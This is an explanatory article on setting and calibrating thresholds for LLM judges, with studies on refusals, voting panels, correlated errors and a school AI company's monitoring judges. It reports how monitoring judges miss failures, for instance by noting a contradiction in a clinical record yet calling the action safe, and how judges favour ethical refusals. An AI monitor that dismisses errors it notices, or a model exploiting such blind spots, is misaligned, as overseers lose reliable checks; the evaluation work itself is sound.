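| Refusal type | Users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical: won / lost / tied | 8% / 51% / 41% | 31% / 50% / 19% | 27% / 58% / 15% |
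| Technical: won / lost / tied | 16% / 46% / 39% | 27% / 59% / 14% | 24% / 66% / 9% |

Ethical refusals won nearly four times as often with GPT-4o as with users. This is partly because the judges called fewer ties, but with ties left out, ethical refusals still won 14% of the time with users, compared with 38% with GPT-4o and 32% with Llama. The figures for technical refusals were much closer, at 26%, 31% and 27%. So the judges favoured refusals that cited ethical reasons, not refusals in general.

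This result doesn't show over-rejection. The judges were more lenient than users towards the ethical refusals. They may have been harsher towards the competing answers, but we can't tell from a comparison between two answers whether the judge would have rejected either one by itself. The users may also have wanted something that a responsible service shouldn't provide, and Pasch deliberately takes no position on whose preference was better.

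The role of safety training is also an inference. It fits the difference between ethical and technical refusals, but Pasch didn't compare otherwise similar models with and without that training, and says the study can't identify the cause.

Judges can also be more lenient than people about harm. *PowerBench* (2026), a benchmark of requests that would shift power from some people to others, used DeepSeek V4 Flash as its judge. Most annotators marked 6 of 60 responses as harmful, while the judge marked none. The sample is small, though, and the annotators agreed only moderately with one another (kappa 0.42).

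A model's character, the values and dispositions its developer trains into it, can also affect its judgments. Garg (2026), in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, had models with different characters score the same stories and found that the judge's character shifted the scores. Judges only slightly favoured stories by models with their own character or from their own model family, so favouritism explains little of the shift.

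With a fixed threshold, a story could therefore pass with one judge and fail with another that has a different character. The judges would differ in preference, but we couldn't call either too strict without knowing which stories people find acceptable.

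## How is a judge's threshold set from human labels?

A team that knows its judge is too strict can lower the threshold. Human labels show how far to lower it and what that will cost. The procedure has five steps:

1. Get a graded score from the judge for each output.
2. Have people accept or reject a sample of outputs, which becomes the calibration set.
3. Sweep the threshold, which means trying every possible cut-off on the calibration set and counting the false rejections and false acceptances at each.
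4. Choose the cut-off that best meets a stated target.
5. Measure the error rates at that cut-off on other labelled outputs that played no part in the choice.

For a yes/no judge, the first job is to get a score that can be swept.

### Getting a graded score

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that it might write next. When a judge answers yes or no, the probability it gave to "yes" can serve as a score. *ReGround* (2026) used this method to rank passages by whether they helped answer a reviewer's comment. With a for the log-probability of the accepting token and r for that of the rejecting one, the score is

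eᵃ / (eᵃ + eʳ).

If the judge gives "yes" a probability of 0.2 and "no" a probability of 0.6, the score is 0.25. The judge's verdict is no, but the output would pass a threshold of 0.2.

Reading these probabilities can be awkward. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026) used judges that reasoned before giving a rating from 1 to 5, so its software had to distinguish the rating from other digits, such as the one in "Step 2". Gemini 2.5 Flash returned probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens, so the paper assigned a tiny probability to any rating missing from that list.

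For a judge that gives ratings, the usual score is the probability-weighted average, which is the sum of each possible rating multiplied by its probability. Suppose a judge gives one output a 3 with probability 0.5, a 4 with probability 0.4 and a 5 with probability 0.1, and gives another a 3 with probability 0.5, a 2 with probability 0.4 and a 1 with probability 0.1. The likeliest rating is 3 for both, but the averages are 3.6 and 2.4. Using only the likeliest rating loses this difference. *TrustJudge* (2025) identifies this loss of information as a main reason why judges' scores contradict their direct comparisons of the same answers. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that taking the likeliest rating produced the most ties between answers, and that the average could often separate the tied ones. Ties matter because outputs with the same score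 get the same verdict at every threshold.

If the provider doesn't return probabilities, the team can run the judge several times and use the share of runs that accept. Five runs give only six possible scores. *LLMs as Architects and Critics for Multi-Source Opinion Summarization* (2025) sampled about 100 ratings per summary to estimate the probabilities, which soon becomes expensive. The verdicts also have to vary between runs. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini's verdicts had a flip rate of 13.3% at temperature 1 and 2.8% at temperature 0. If a judge nearly always gives the same verdict on the same output, most outputs score 0% or 100%, and moving the threshold between those values changes little.

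The simplest method is to ask the judge to write a number, but a coarse scale allows few possible thresholds. On a scale from 1 to 5, lowering the threshold from 4 to 3 accepts every output rated 3. After a similar one-point reduction, the judge accepted many of the flawed security reports described earlier.

A scale from 0 to 5 with decimals would fit the results of two studies that seem to disagree about which scale is best. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) had ten models rate the sentiment and toxicity of sentences. After conversion to a seven-point scale, ratings from 0 to 1 or 0 to 100 were off by an average of 0.44 points per sentence, compared with 0.55 for the two coarser scales. Part of that difference arose because models overrated toxicity on a scale from −3 to 3. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues,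 2026) had 12 graduate students and six models score 150 items. Agreement between the students and the models, where 1 is perfect, was 0.853 on a scale from 0 to 5, 0.805 from 0 to 10 and 0.840 from 0 to 100. All three scales allowed fractions, so the study compared numerical ranges, not how many different ratings a judge could give.

A scale with many levels doesn't help if the judge uses only a few. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) compared 33 LLM judge set-ups with workers who had rated AI responses to tasks from their own occupations. On the nine-point scale, Llama 3.3 70B gave nearly every response an 8. No threshold could separate those responses well, because any cut-off up to 8 accepts almost all of them and a cut-off of 9 rejects almost all of them.

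### Labelling and sweeping

Kim, Ha and colleagues (2025) describe a typical sweep in *ObjexMT*. Their judge, GPT-4.1, scored from 0 to 1 how closely a sentence matched a reference sentence in meaning. Two experts sorted 300 pairs into four levels of similarity, and the researchers counted the top two as acceptable. They then tried every threshold from 0.00 to 1.00 in steps of 0.01 and chose the one with the highest F1 (explained below), which was 0.66.

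At that threshold, recall was 0.970 and precision was 0.824, so the judge falsely rejected 3% of the acceptable pairs, and about 18% of the pairs it accepted were unacceptable. (The 18% isn't the false acceptance rate, which is a share of the unacceptable pairs.) Kim and colleagues measured both figures on the same 300 pairs they used to choose the threshold, so the results are probably a little too good. The threshold that performs best on a sample does so partly by chance, which is why the last step of the procedure needs fresh labels.

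A threshold chosen this way can work well on new cases if the scores separate good from bad. *When the Right Answer Is Missing* (2026) tested a model called Jev on multiple-choice questions that sometimes had no correct option. On arithmetic questions, Jev's default threshold caught 7% of the cases where the right answer was missing. A threshold chosen on separate development questions raised that to 79% on new questions, while accuracy on questions that did have a right answer fell from 99% to 97%. Small calibration sets are less dependable. In *Benchmarking candidate coverage and rejection policy transfer in typed decision models* (2026), a threshold that kept false rejections to 5% on 60 labelled cases gave 5.8% on test data.

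How many labels are enough? Suppose people have labelled 100 outputs as acceptable and the judge rejects 30 of them. The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 / 100) ≈ 0.09,

or 9 percentage points, so the true false rejection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 21% to 39%. Reducing the margin to 3 points would take about 900 acceptable outputs.

The false acceptance rate depends only on the unacceptable outputs, which are often scarcer than acceptable ones. If 30% of outputs are bad, a random sample with 100 good ones will contain about 43 bad ones. A false acceptance rate of 10% measured on 43 outputs has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. The team can find more bad outputs by labeling extra low-scoring ones, but it then has to weight the results by how common each score is, as with the evenly split sample of database queries.

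### What should the threshold aim for?

A natural target is the human acceptance rate. If people accept 70% of the outputs, the team lowers the threshold until the judge accepts 70% too. This closes the acceptance gap by definition, and it makes sense if the team only wants to report an overall pass rate. But the judge can still make many errors when the gap is zero, as Judge B did.

Another common target is the highest F1, which combines precision and recall into one number. With acceptance as the positive class,

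F1 = 2 × correct acceptances / (2 × correct acceptances + false acceptances + false rejections).

The F1 formula doesn't include correct rejections, so when most outputs are good, a judge can get a high F1 by accepting nearly everything. If 70% of outputs are good, accepting all of them gives an F1 of 0.82.

The third target is the lowest expected cost, which requires the team to say how bad each kind of error is. Let C_FA be the cost of a false acceptance and C_FR the cost of a false rejection, and assume that correct verdicts cost nothing. If an output has probability p of being acceptable, then accepting it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FA, because it is unacceptable with probability 1 − p. Rejecting it has an expected cost of p × C_FR. Accepting is at least as cheap when

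(1 − p) × C_FA ≤ p × C_FR,

which rearranges to

p ≥ C_FA / (C_FA + C_FR).

If accepting a bad output does as much harm as rejecting a good one, the judge should accept any output that is at least 50% likely to be acceptable. The threshold rises if a support team needs 20 minutes to correct a wrong answer, while a person needs only 5 minutes to review and release a good answer that the judge blocked. A false acceptance then takes four times as long to fix as a false rejection, so the judge should accept only outputs that are at least 80% likely to be acceptable.

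### A worked example

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 outputs, people accept 700 and reject 300. The judge's scores follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 and means of 1.5 for the acceptable outputs and 0 for the unacceptable ones (in signal detection terms, d′ is 1.5). The judge's initial threshold is 1.5, so it rejects half of the acceptable outputs.

To apply the cost rule, we need the probability that an output with score s is acceptable. The ratio of the two bell curves' heights at s is e^(1.5s − 1.125), and there are 700 good outputs for every 300 bad ones, so the odds that the output is acceptable are

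(700 / 300) × e^(1.5s − 1.125).

A probability of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, so setting the expression equal to 4 and solving for s gives a threshold of about 1.11. The table compares this with the other targets. Its last column counts each false rejection as 1 and each false acceptance as 4.

| Target | Threshold | False rejections | False acceptances | Outputs accepted | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
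| None (the judge as it stands) | 1.50 | 350 | 20 | 370 | 430 |
| Lowest cost, false acceptances four times as costly | 1.11 | 244 | 40 | 496 | 404 |
| Match the human acceptance rate | 0.43 | 100 | 100 | 700 | 500 |
| Lowest cost, both errors equally costly | 0.19 | 66 | 128 | 762 | 578 |
| Highest F1 | 0.01 | 48 | 149 | 801 | 643 |

If a false acceptance is four times as bad as a false rejection, the best threshold still leaves the judge much stricter than the humans, with an acceptance gap of −20 points. Closing the gap would raise the total weighted error from 430 to 500, so leaving the judge alone would have been better. The original threshold would be best if a false acceptance were about 7.2 times as bad as a false rejection. Whether a judge is too strict therefore depends on how bad each kind of error is, as well as on what people would have accepted.

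A different ratio could justify a judge that looks far too lenient. If a false rejection were four times as bad as a false acceptance, the best threshold would be about −0.74. The judge would then reject only 9 good outputs but accept 231 of the 300 bad ones.

The threshold with the highest F1 accepts half of the bad outputs. It also depends on an arbitrary choice of which class counts as positive. If rejection were the positive class, F1 on the same scores would peak at a threshold of about 0.64, with 136 false rejections and 78 false acceptances. F1 is therefore a poor target unless it reflects what the team cares about.

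Teams that can't quantify the harm from each kind of error can limit one error rate and minimise the other. In this example, keeping false acceptances to 10% of the bad outputs requires a threshold of about 1.28, which rejects about 290 good outputs. The limit has to hold on future outputs as well as on the calibration set, so the threshold needs a safety margin. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) does this for the related problem of how certain a judge must be before it gives a verdict at all. It uses labelled data to choose a cut-off that keeps the error rate among those verdicts below a set limit with, say, 95% probability.

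The best threshold also depends on the share of outputs that are bad. If half were bad and the two bell curves stayed the same, the best threshold at the four-to-one ratio would rise from 1.11 to 1.67, because an output with any given score would be less likely to be acceptable. The calibration set should therefore have the same proportions of good and bad outputs as the judge's actual workload, or the team should correct for the difference.

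### Turning scores into probabilities

The cost rule needs a probability, but a judge's raw score usually isn't one. An output that scores 0.8 may have a 60% or a 95% chance of being acceptable. In the worked example we could calculate the probability because we knew the two bell curves. With a real judge, the team has to estimate it from human labels.

Platt scaling does this by fitting an S-shaped curve. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) gives the formula as

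p = 1 / (1 + e^(A·s + B)),

where s is the raw score, and A and B are two numbers chosen to fit the labels in the calibration set. In the worked example, the correct values are A = −1.5 and B ≈ 0.28, and a score of 1.11 then gives a probability of 0.80, as it should.

Isotonic regression requires only that the estimated probability of people accepting an output never falls as the judge's score rises. Suppose people accepted 10% of the outputs that a judge scored 1, 40% of those scored 2, 30% of those scored 3, 70% of those scored 4 and 90% of those scored 5. Because the rate drops from 40% to 30%, the method pools the outputs scored 2 and 3. If the two groups are the same size, both get a probability of 35%.

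Isotonic regression's flexibility requires more data. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) compared calibration methods on the combined scores of several judges and found Platt scaling to be the most robust default. Isotonic regression overfitted to noise in the calibration set when the judges produced only a few distinct scores.

Neither method can reverse the judge's ranking of two outputs, as long as higher scores generally go with better outputs. If output X has a higher raw score than output Y, X's calibrated probability will be at least as high. Accepting everything with a calibrated probability of at least 0.8 is therefore the same as accepting everything above some raw score, which a sweep over the raw scores would already have included. Calibration doesn't improve the judge's ROC curve. If the judge scores a bad output above a good one, no threshold on either kind of score can accept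 the good one and reject the bad one. Isotonic regression can even remove possible thresholds, since the outputs scored 2 and 3 in the example now have the same probability and must get the same verdict.

In the hospital study *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a jury of three LLMs scored diagnoses more harshly than panels of experts did. The researchers calibrated the jury by fitting isotonic regressions to 330 expert evaluations, including 300 of LLM diagnoses. This removed the average difference between the jury and the experts, as the method guarantees. But it also narrowed the range of the jury's scores, because it raised them while the top score stayed at 5.

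A calibration method can improve the ranking only if it uses information that the score doesn't contain. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) added the length of each response, because judges often favour long responses whatever their quality. Two responses with the same raw score could then get different calibrated scores, and the ranking became more accurate.

### The right acceptance rate, the wrong outputs

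Lyu and Thompson's study shows that a corrected acceptance rate can mean little. The workers rated responses from 1 to 9, where 7 meant minimally sufficient without edits. They found 61.1% of the 4,501 test responses acceptable by that standard. The judges' acceptance rates ranged from 3.0% (Claude Opus 4.7) to 97.9% (Llama 3.3 70B), with a median of 43.9%, and 29 of the 33 set-ups gave lower scores on average than the workers did. The set-ups are variations on a few models, so they aren't 33 independent pieces of evidence, but as a group they were clearly strict.

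Lyu and Thompson illustrate the problem with an invented example. A worker rates five summaries 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, and a judge rates the same summaries 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. At a threshold of 7, the worker accepts three and the judge accepts none. The judge ranks the summaries in the same order as the worker, so lowering its threshold to 3 would make it accept the same three.

The real judges ranked responses much less well. When a worker had scored one response to a task above another, the best judge put them in the same order 65.8% of the time, counting ties as half right. A simple statistical model that used only the words in each response did so 64.3% of the time. Isotonic regression almost eliminated the judges' average bias, but the calibrated scores explained at most 8.5% of the variation in individual workers' ratings. Some of the remaining variation must be noise, because only one worker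 rated each response.

Calibration also has to predict the right quantity. When the researchers calibrated scores to predict the workers' average rating and then applied the threshold of 7, the acceptance rate was still off by a median of 10.7 percentage points. This can happen when workers disagree. If half of them rate a type of response 8 and half rate it 5, the average is 6.5, so the threshold rejects all such responses even though half of the workers would accept them. Calibrating directly to the probability of acceptance reduced the error to 0.1 percentage points or less, but giving every response the acceptance rate observed in the calibration data, without using a judge, matched the overall rate about as well.

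*Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, 2026) describes a judge that needed no correction. The judge, Llama 3.1 8B, a small and now old model, compared answers to questions about videos with reference answers. Two people labelled 200 of the answers from one benchmark, NExT-QA, and Claude Opus 4.7 settled the 30 cases on which they disagreed. With one set of example verdicts in its prompt, the judge accepted 55.0% of the answers, compared with 56.5% for the human consensus.

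The judge rejected 36 of the 113 acceptable answers (32%) and accepted 33 of the 87 unacceptable ones (38%). These errors nearly cancelled out, so the acceptance gap was only −1.5 points even though the judge was poor at separating acceptable answers from unacceptable ones (d′ was about 0.8). With a lower threshold, it would have accepted some of the 36, but also more of the unacceptable answers.

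### Can examples or temperature replace the threshold?

If a judge gives no graded score, a team might try to make it more lenient by changing its prompt or settings. Ahmad and colleagues tested one such change by keeping the answers fixed and varying how many of the four example verdicts in the judge's prompt were acceptances.

| Acceptances among the four examples | Judge's acceptance rate | False rejections (of 113) | False acceptances (of 87) |
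|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.0% | 30 | 33 |
| 2 (first set) | 55.5% | 42 | 40 |
| 2 (second set) | 55.0% | 36 | 33 |
| 3 | 86.0% | 7 | 66 |

Going from two acceptances to three raised the judge's acceptance rate by about 30 points, but going from two to one didn't lower it. On a second benchmark, MSVD-QA, the rate was between 61.5% and 66.0% with one or two acceptances and 83.0% with three. Compared with the second balanced set, the lenient prompt left d′ at about 0.8 on NExT-QA and moved the criterion from about −0.1 to −1.1, so most of the change looks like a shift in the threshold. Changing the number of acceptances is still a poor way to control the threshold, because it produces one large step and works in only one direction.

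Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge was already biased towards accepting answers, so accepting examples pushed it further, while rejecting examples first had to overcome that bias. Their results give this limited support, since without the extra accepting example, the judge accepted about as many answers as people did. The lenient set of examples also had a different mix of question types, and there was only one such set. The judge chose "yes" or "no", whichever had the higher probability, so recording the difference between the two probabilities would have tested the explanation. It would also have given them a graded score with a threshold they could move in small steps.

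Temperature is no better as a control. For a judge that answers with a single token, a temperature of T raises the odds of a yes to the power 1/T. If the odds are 1 to 9 at a temperature of 1, they are 1 to 3 at a temperature of 2 and 1 to 81 at 0.5. Changing the temperature moves the odds closer to even or further away but never past even, so the more likely verdict stays the same. A higher temperature makes the judge accept more of the outputs it would normally reject and reject more of those it would normally accept, which adds random errors in both directions.

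Experiments with judges support this. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), changing the temperature from 0 to 0.7 moved the average essay score by at most 9 points out of 1,000 for each of 11 judges. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) had a judge score the same 30 responses five times at each of three temperatures. The typical spread of the five scores grew from 0.07 at temperature 0 to 1.01 at temperature 1, but the average scores tracked the intended ranking equally well. Li and colleagues found that temperature barely changed how closely two judges agreed with people. The extra randomness is useful mainly when combining scores from repeated runs. *Rating Roulette* (2025) found that a majority vote over three runs matched human judgments better than a single run typically did, and that switching off sampling lowered accuracy.

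Temperature has larger effects on a model's own answers, but Cacioli found that it changes discrimination along with the criterion. Measured discrimination rose with temperature even though the models answered fewer questions correctly. Instructions to be cautious made the two instruction-tuned models refuse 8–11% of questions and reduced discrimination, but hardly moved the criterion. These were small models answering trivia questions, so judges may respond differently.

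Changing a judge's instructions can move its threshold, as the strict and lenient safety policies showed, but nobody can predict by how much. Vaugrante and Hagendorff had judges mark answers to difficult questions as correct or incorrect, and varied how detailed the instructions were. Accuracy hardly changed, but 81% of the judges' errors were false acceptances with the shortest prompt, compared with 52% with the longest. The exact percentages are uncertain because most of the reference verdicts came from near-unanimous agreement among the same judges. A team that rewrites its judge's prompt should still assume that the old threshold no longer applies, and repeat the sweep.

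## What gets through when a judge is made less strict?

When bad outputs are rare, a strict judge's false alarms can far outnumber its correct rejections. Suppose a judge monitors 100,000 outputs, of which 100 are bad. If it rejects 1% of the good ones, it raises 999 false alarms. Even if it catches all 100 bad outputs, only about 9% of its rejections are correct.

In that situation, a less strict judge can help people find more failures, even though it misses some. Suppose the team relaxes the judge until it rejects only 0.1% of good outputs and catches 70 of the 100 bad ones. It then rejects about 170 outputs, and reviewers who read them all will find 70 failures. If they had instead read a random 170 of the strict judge's 1,099 rejections, they would have found about 15.

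*HALLMARK* (2026) tested tools that look for fake references in papers. When 2% of references are fake, the best tools flag 6 to 10 references for every fake one they find. The most aggressive tools detect at least 87% of the fakes, but they flag more than 35 references for each one they find.

### How MagicSchool cut its false alarms

MagicSchool makes lesson planners, chatbots and other AI tools for schools. It moderates conversations in real time and also uses LLM judges to check the tools' output afterwards for problems such as mishandled student distress, factual errors and excessive praise. A rejection only flags the output for analysts, who decide whether the product needs to change.

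*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse et al., 2026) describes how false alarms came to dominate these flags. Over six months, the judges recorded 140,000 failures in 2.5 million evaluations. A second model re-examined the failures and didn't corroborate 94% of them. It may have been wrong about some, so the true share of false alarms may differ from 94%. When a vendor upgraded the model behind the factual accuracy judge, the pass rate fell from 97% to 11% in a day. The team had to investigate before it could conclude that only the measurement had changed.

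The team then adjusted 21 judges, each looking for one kind of failure. Sixteen of them now assess an output up to three, four or five times and flag it only if they reject it every time. Each judge stops at the first acceptance, so a good output usually needs little more than one run. Split verdicts go into a log but not into the analysts' main queue.

The team also chose a model for each judge. Claude Sonnet 4.5 handles most questions of tone and teaching, GPT-5.4 does most checks of structure and mathematics, and Claude Haiku 4.5 does one cheaper check.

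Finally, the team softened most of the rubrics so that only clear, material failures count. Under the old flattery rubric, the judge rejected a response if it contained three phrases of excessive praise close together. The new one requires at least five, and the praise must visibly displace educational content. The judge must also accept a response if rejecting it would require counting phrases sentence by sentence.

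To compare the old and new settings, the team had all 21 judges assess each of 2,482 answers that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote to synthetic requests. One answer could therefore receive several flags.

| | Old settings | New settings |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with at least one flag | 2,086 | 72 |
| Flags | 4,002 | 88 |
| Confirmed failures | 24 | 43 |
| False alarms | 3,978 | 45 |
| Share of flags that were correct | 0.6% | 48.9% |

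An analyst would have found one real failure in every 167 of the old flags, compared with about one in two under the new settings. However, 30 of the 43 confirmed failures were truncated or malformed responses. The 20 flags for incomplete answers are all counted as false alarms in the main text but described as genuine in a table caption. The other 13 confirmed failures were among the 38 flags for everything else, including safety, teaching and mathematics.

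The more lenient judges found more failures partly because the team didn't relax everything. It added stricter language on priority failures to nine rubrics, and the mathematics judge flagged slightly more answers than before.

The audits also differed. People checked all 88 new flags, but Rohlfs and colleagues used fixed rules to dismiss many of the 4,002 old ones and had people assess the rest. If they wrongly dismissed 2% of the 3,978 flags they counted as false alarms, they missed about 80 real failures, more than the new settings found in total. They also don't report how many of the original 24 failures the new settings still flag.

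The team tuned the judges on the same 2,482 answers, so the false alarm rate on new material may be higher. It also didn't test the three changes separately. For three of the judges, using three runs instead of one cut flags by about 40% with the rubric unchanged. Five judges still use a single run, so their improvement must come from the changes to the rubric and the model. One of these, the readability judge, went from flagging 11.3% of answers to none. Rohlfs and colleagues think the rubric changes helped most.

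The same methods failed on five other judges, which check whether a response follows long sets of instructions. Even at their best settings, these judges flagged between 2% and 21% of the answers. The team didn't count them among the 21 judges.

### What does the safety check show?

To check whether the relaxed judges still caught serious failures, the team also assembled 570 synthetic responses, each with an unmistakable failure of one type. In one, a student's essay mentions thoughts of self-harm, and the AI comments only on the essay. With the new settings, the judges caught all 570. With the old settings, individual judges had caught between 73% and 100% of their cases.

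The smallest of the 21 sets had 12 cases. A judge that catches a share r of all severe failures of its type would catch all 12 with probability r¹². That probability is 2.5% when r is 73.5%, so Rohlfs and colleagues give 73.5% as the lower end of the 95% confidence interval. For the largest set, with 79 cases, the lower end is 95.4%.

Even these bounds are probably too favourable, because they were calculated as if the cases were a random sample that played no part in the tuning. Rohlfs and colleagues discarded cases that people found borderline or on which people and LLM judges disagreed. They also rejected any settings for the most critical judges that missed a severe case. They acknowledge that the check is somewhat circular and doesn't measure how many moderate failures get through.

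Requiring all five runs to reject an output is most likely to let moderate failures through. Suppose each run rejects a severe failure 99.9% of the time and a moderate one 80% of the time. If the runs were independent, all five would reject the severe failure 99.5% of the time but the moderate one only 33% of the time. The safety check would look nearly perfect even though two-thirds of moderate failures got through. Real runs of the same judge tend to agree, so fewer should get through in practice, but nobody measured this. The logged split verdicts would be a good place to look for missed failures, because a single run might have rejected those outputs.

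Some of the softened rubrics let moderate failures through by design. Six of the judges, including those for weak arguments and shallow explanations, now flag a response only if the failure dominates it, so a single instance is no longer enough. That makes sense if the analysts wouldn't change the product over one weak argument, but the lower flag rate then partly reflects a new definition of failure.

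A judge can also notice an error and decide that it doesn't matter. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) planted errors in records of AI agents doing clinical tasks. In nine of 40 "safe" verdicts the researchers reviewed, the judge's explanation acknowledged that a value contradicted the patient's record. Judges were also worse at detecting missing steps than wrong doses or wrong patient identifiers. A rubric that reserves rejection for clear and material failures could lead judges to dismiss more of the errors they notice, so a safety check should include errors that are easy to see but easy to underestimate.

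A low flag rate can mean that a judge misses most problems. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), the judge of a live AI agent that handled customers' transactions caught fewer than a quarter of the systematic problems that people had confirmed. Its rubric covered only the user's intent, the brand's voice and personalisation, and the judge did worse the more a problem was spread across turns of the conversation. MagicSchool's analysts could have missed problems like these under both the old and new settings if they had relied only on flags, but the company also investigates failures that users report.

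### Voting rules as thresholds

Requiring every run to reject an output is one of several voting rules. If three judges vote, the number that accept is a score from 0 to 3, and the rule sets the threshold on that score.

Suppose each of three judges wrongly rejects 20% of good outputs and wrongly accepts 20% of bad ones, and their errors are independent. If all three must accept an output for it to pass, the panel rejects 48.8% of good outputs (1 − 0.8³) and accepts 0.8% of bad ones (0.2³). If one acceptance is enough, the panel rejects an output only when all three judges do, so it rejects 0.8% of good outputs and accepts 48.8% of bad ones.

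| Acceptances required | False rejection rate | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 48.8% | 0.8% |
| 2 of 3 | 10.4% | 10.4% |
| 1 of 3 | 0.8% | 48.8% |

The minority veto on student feedback, described earlier, was an intermediate rule of this kind. MagicSchool's rule matches the bottom row, except that it uses several runs of one judge.

Ullah and Serwadda (2026) measured the same trade-off in *Vibe Coding on Trial*. They had six open models judge 492 database queries and formed every possible jury from these models. A jury accepted a query only if all its members did. The researchers ran the queries on ten test databases to determine which were correct.

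Some single judges accepted nearly all the correct queries but also more than 60% of the wrong ones. The best juries of two or three still accepted nearly all the correct queries and only somewhat fewer of the wrong ones. Juries of four or five accepted few wrong queries but also fewer correct ones. Juries that included the two strongest models were often among the best. These judges were all relatively weak, so stronger models might do better at every jury size.

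A strict rule for checking mathematical proofs also reduced false acceptances but increased false rejections. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, had GPT-5 mini check each proof as a whole and then in progressively smaller parts, and rejected it if any check found an error. On 1,000 human-graded proofs, this raised the false rejection rate from 8% for a single check to 15%, and lowered the false acceptance rate from about 34% to 18%. By the formulas given earlier, the criterion rose from about −0.5 to −0.1, while d′ rose only from 1.8 to 1.9. Most of the method's effect therefore resembles that of a stricter threshold, even though it examines proofs more closely.

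Some of the extra rejections counted as false were correct. Huang and colleagues reviewed 20 such rejections by GPT-5 and found that nine identified critical errors the graders had missed, nine concerned minor errors, and two were baseless. For the much weaker Qwen3-30B, 18 of 20 were baseless.

An intermediate voting rule often works better than a unanimous one. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) ran each of two judges 16 times on proofs from three benchmarks, and set a limit of 5% on the share of valid proofs a voting rule could reject. Rejecting a proof if any run rejected it usually broke this limit. Requiring all 16 runs to reject it stayed within the limit but caught just 20–51% of invalid proofs, depending on the judge and benchmark. The best cut-off for each combination caught 36–83%.

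Those cut-offs were chosen on the same proofs used to measure the results. In a separate test, Nie and colleagues used 100 other valid proofs to find a cut-off that would satisfy the 5% limit with 90% confidence. Even requiring a unanimous rejection didn't meet that standard, so the judge had to accept every proof. With a limit of 10%, it could reject proofs that received at least 15 rejections out of 16. It then caught 17 of 58 invalid proofs and wrongly rejected one of 50 valid ones.

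### When judges make the same mistakes

The three-judge calculation assumed independent errors, but real judges often make mistakes on the same outputs. In the extreme case, three judges that always give the same verdict are no better than one, whatever the voting rule.

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested whether a judge repeats its errors by running it several times on each pair of answers. On a benchmark of deliberately difficult comparisons, the correlation between errors in different runs was 0.94–0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66–0.71 for MiniMax models. Taking a majority vote over five runs instead of using one raised the smallest Qwen3 model's accuracy from 46.3% to 48.2%.

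Yang and colleagues' formula for correlated votes can replace the assumption of independence. It gives every output its own probability of error, so that all judges tend to fail on the hard ones. With e for the average error rate, ρ for the correlation and s = 1/ρ − 1, the probability that all three judges are wrong is

e × (e·s + 1)/(s + 1) × (e·s + 2)/(s + 2).

If e is 0.2 and ρ is 0.7, this comes to about 13%, compared with 0.8% if the judges were independent. Replacing e with 0.8 gives the probability that all three are right, about 73%. Here are the results when all three judges must accept:

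| Correlation between errors | False rejection rate | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 48.8% | 0.8% |
| 0.7 | 27.5% | 13.1% |
| 0.95 | 21.2% | 18.8% |
| 1 (same as one judge) | 20% | 20% |

Correlation therefore makes a unanimous rule less strict than it looks, but also much less protective. Yang and colleagues tested their formula on majority votes over pairs of answers, and it predicted accuracy to within 2 points. The formula may be less accurate for unanimous votes on single outputs.

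Taking the majority verdict of more runs can make a judge less accurate in some cases. Peng and colleagues ran one judge nine times on criteria for coding agents. On about 20% of the criteria, it was wrong more often than right. A single run gave the correct verdict on 10.5% of these criteria, the majority of five runs on 4.4%, and the majority of all nine on none.

Combining different models helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine LLMs from seven model families decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. If k judges have an average error correlation of φ, the number of independent votes they are worth is roughly

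k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ).

The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine gave the same answer, it differed from the majority answer of 100 human annotators 9.1% of the time. For independent judges with the same individual accuracy, that figure would have been about 0.02%. Some of these sentences are ambiguous, so the human majority isn't always the only reasonable answer. But even where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones.

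A panel can help even when its judges share errors. *SynthAVE* (2026) used a panel of 21 model and prompt combinations to check product information for online shops. The 21 combinations were worth about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel still did better than any single combination. Errors were more closely correlated within a model family (0.53) than between families (0.34), so adding a model from another family should help more than adding another prompt.

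Correlated errors also limit what a team can learn from disagreement among judges. In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (Shu, 2026), seven models judged 3,241 programs. The majority was right 82.4% of the time overall, but only 62.1% of the time when the vote was 4–3. Close votes are therefore good candidates for human review, but they accounted for only 35% of the panel's errors, so reviewing them alone would miss the rest.

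### Which uses call for a strict judge?

Lenient settings suit monitoring, where failures are rare and people must check every flag. Missing one failure also matters less if the same fault keeps recurring. If a faulty prompt produces 50 bad responses and the judge has an independent 10% chance of catching each one, it has a more than 99% chance of catching at least one. But if the judge consistently overlooks that kind of fault, it may miss all 50.

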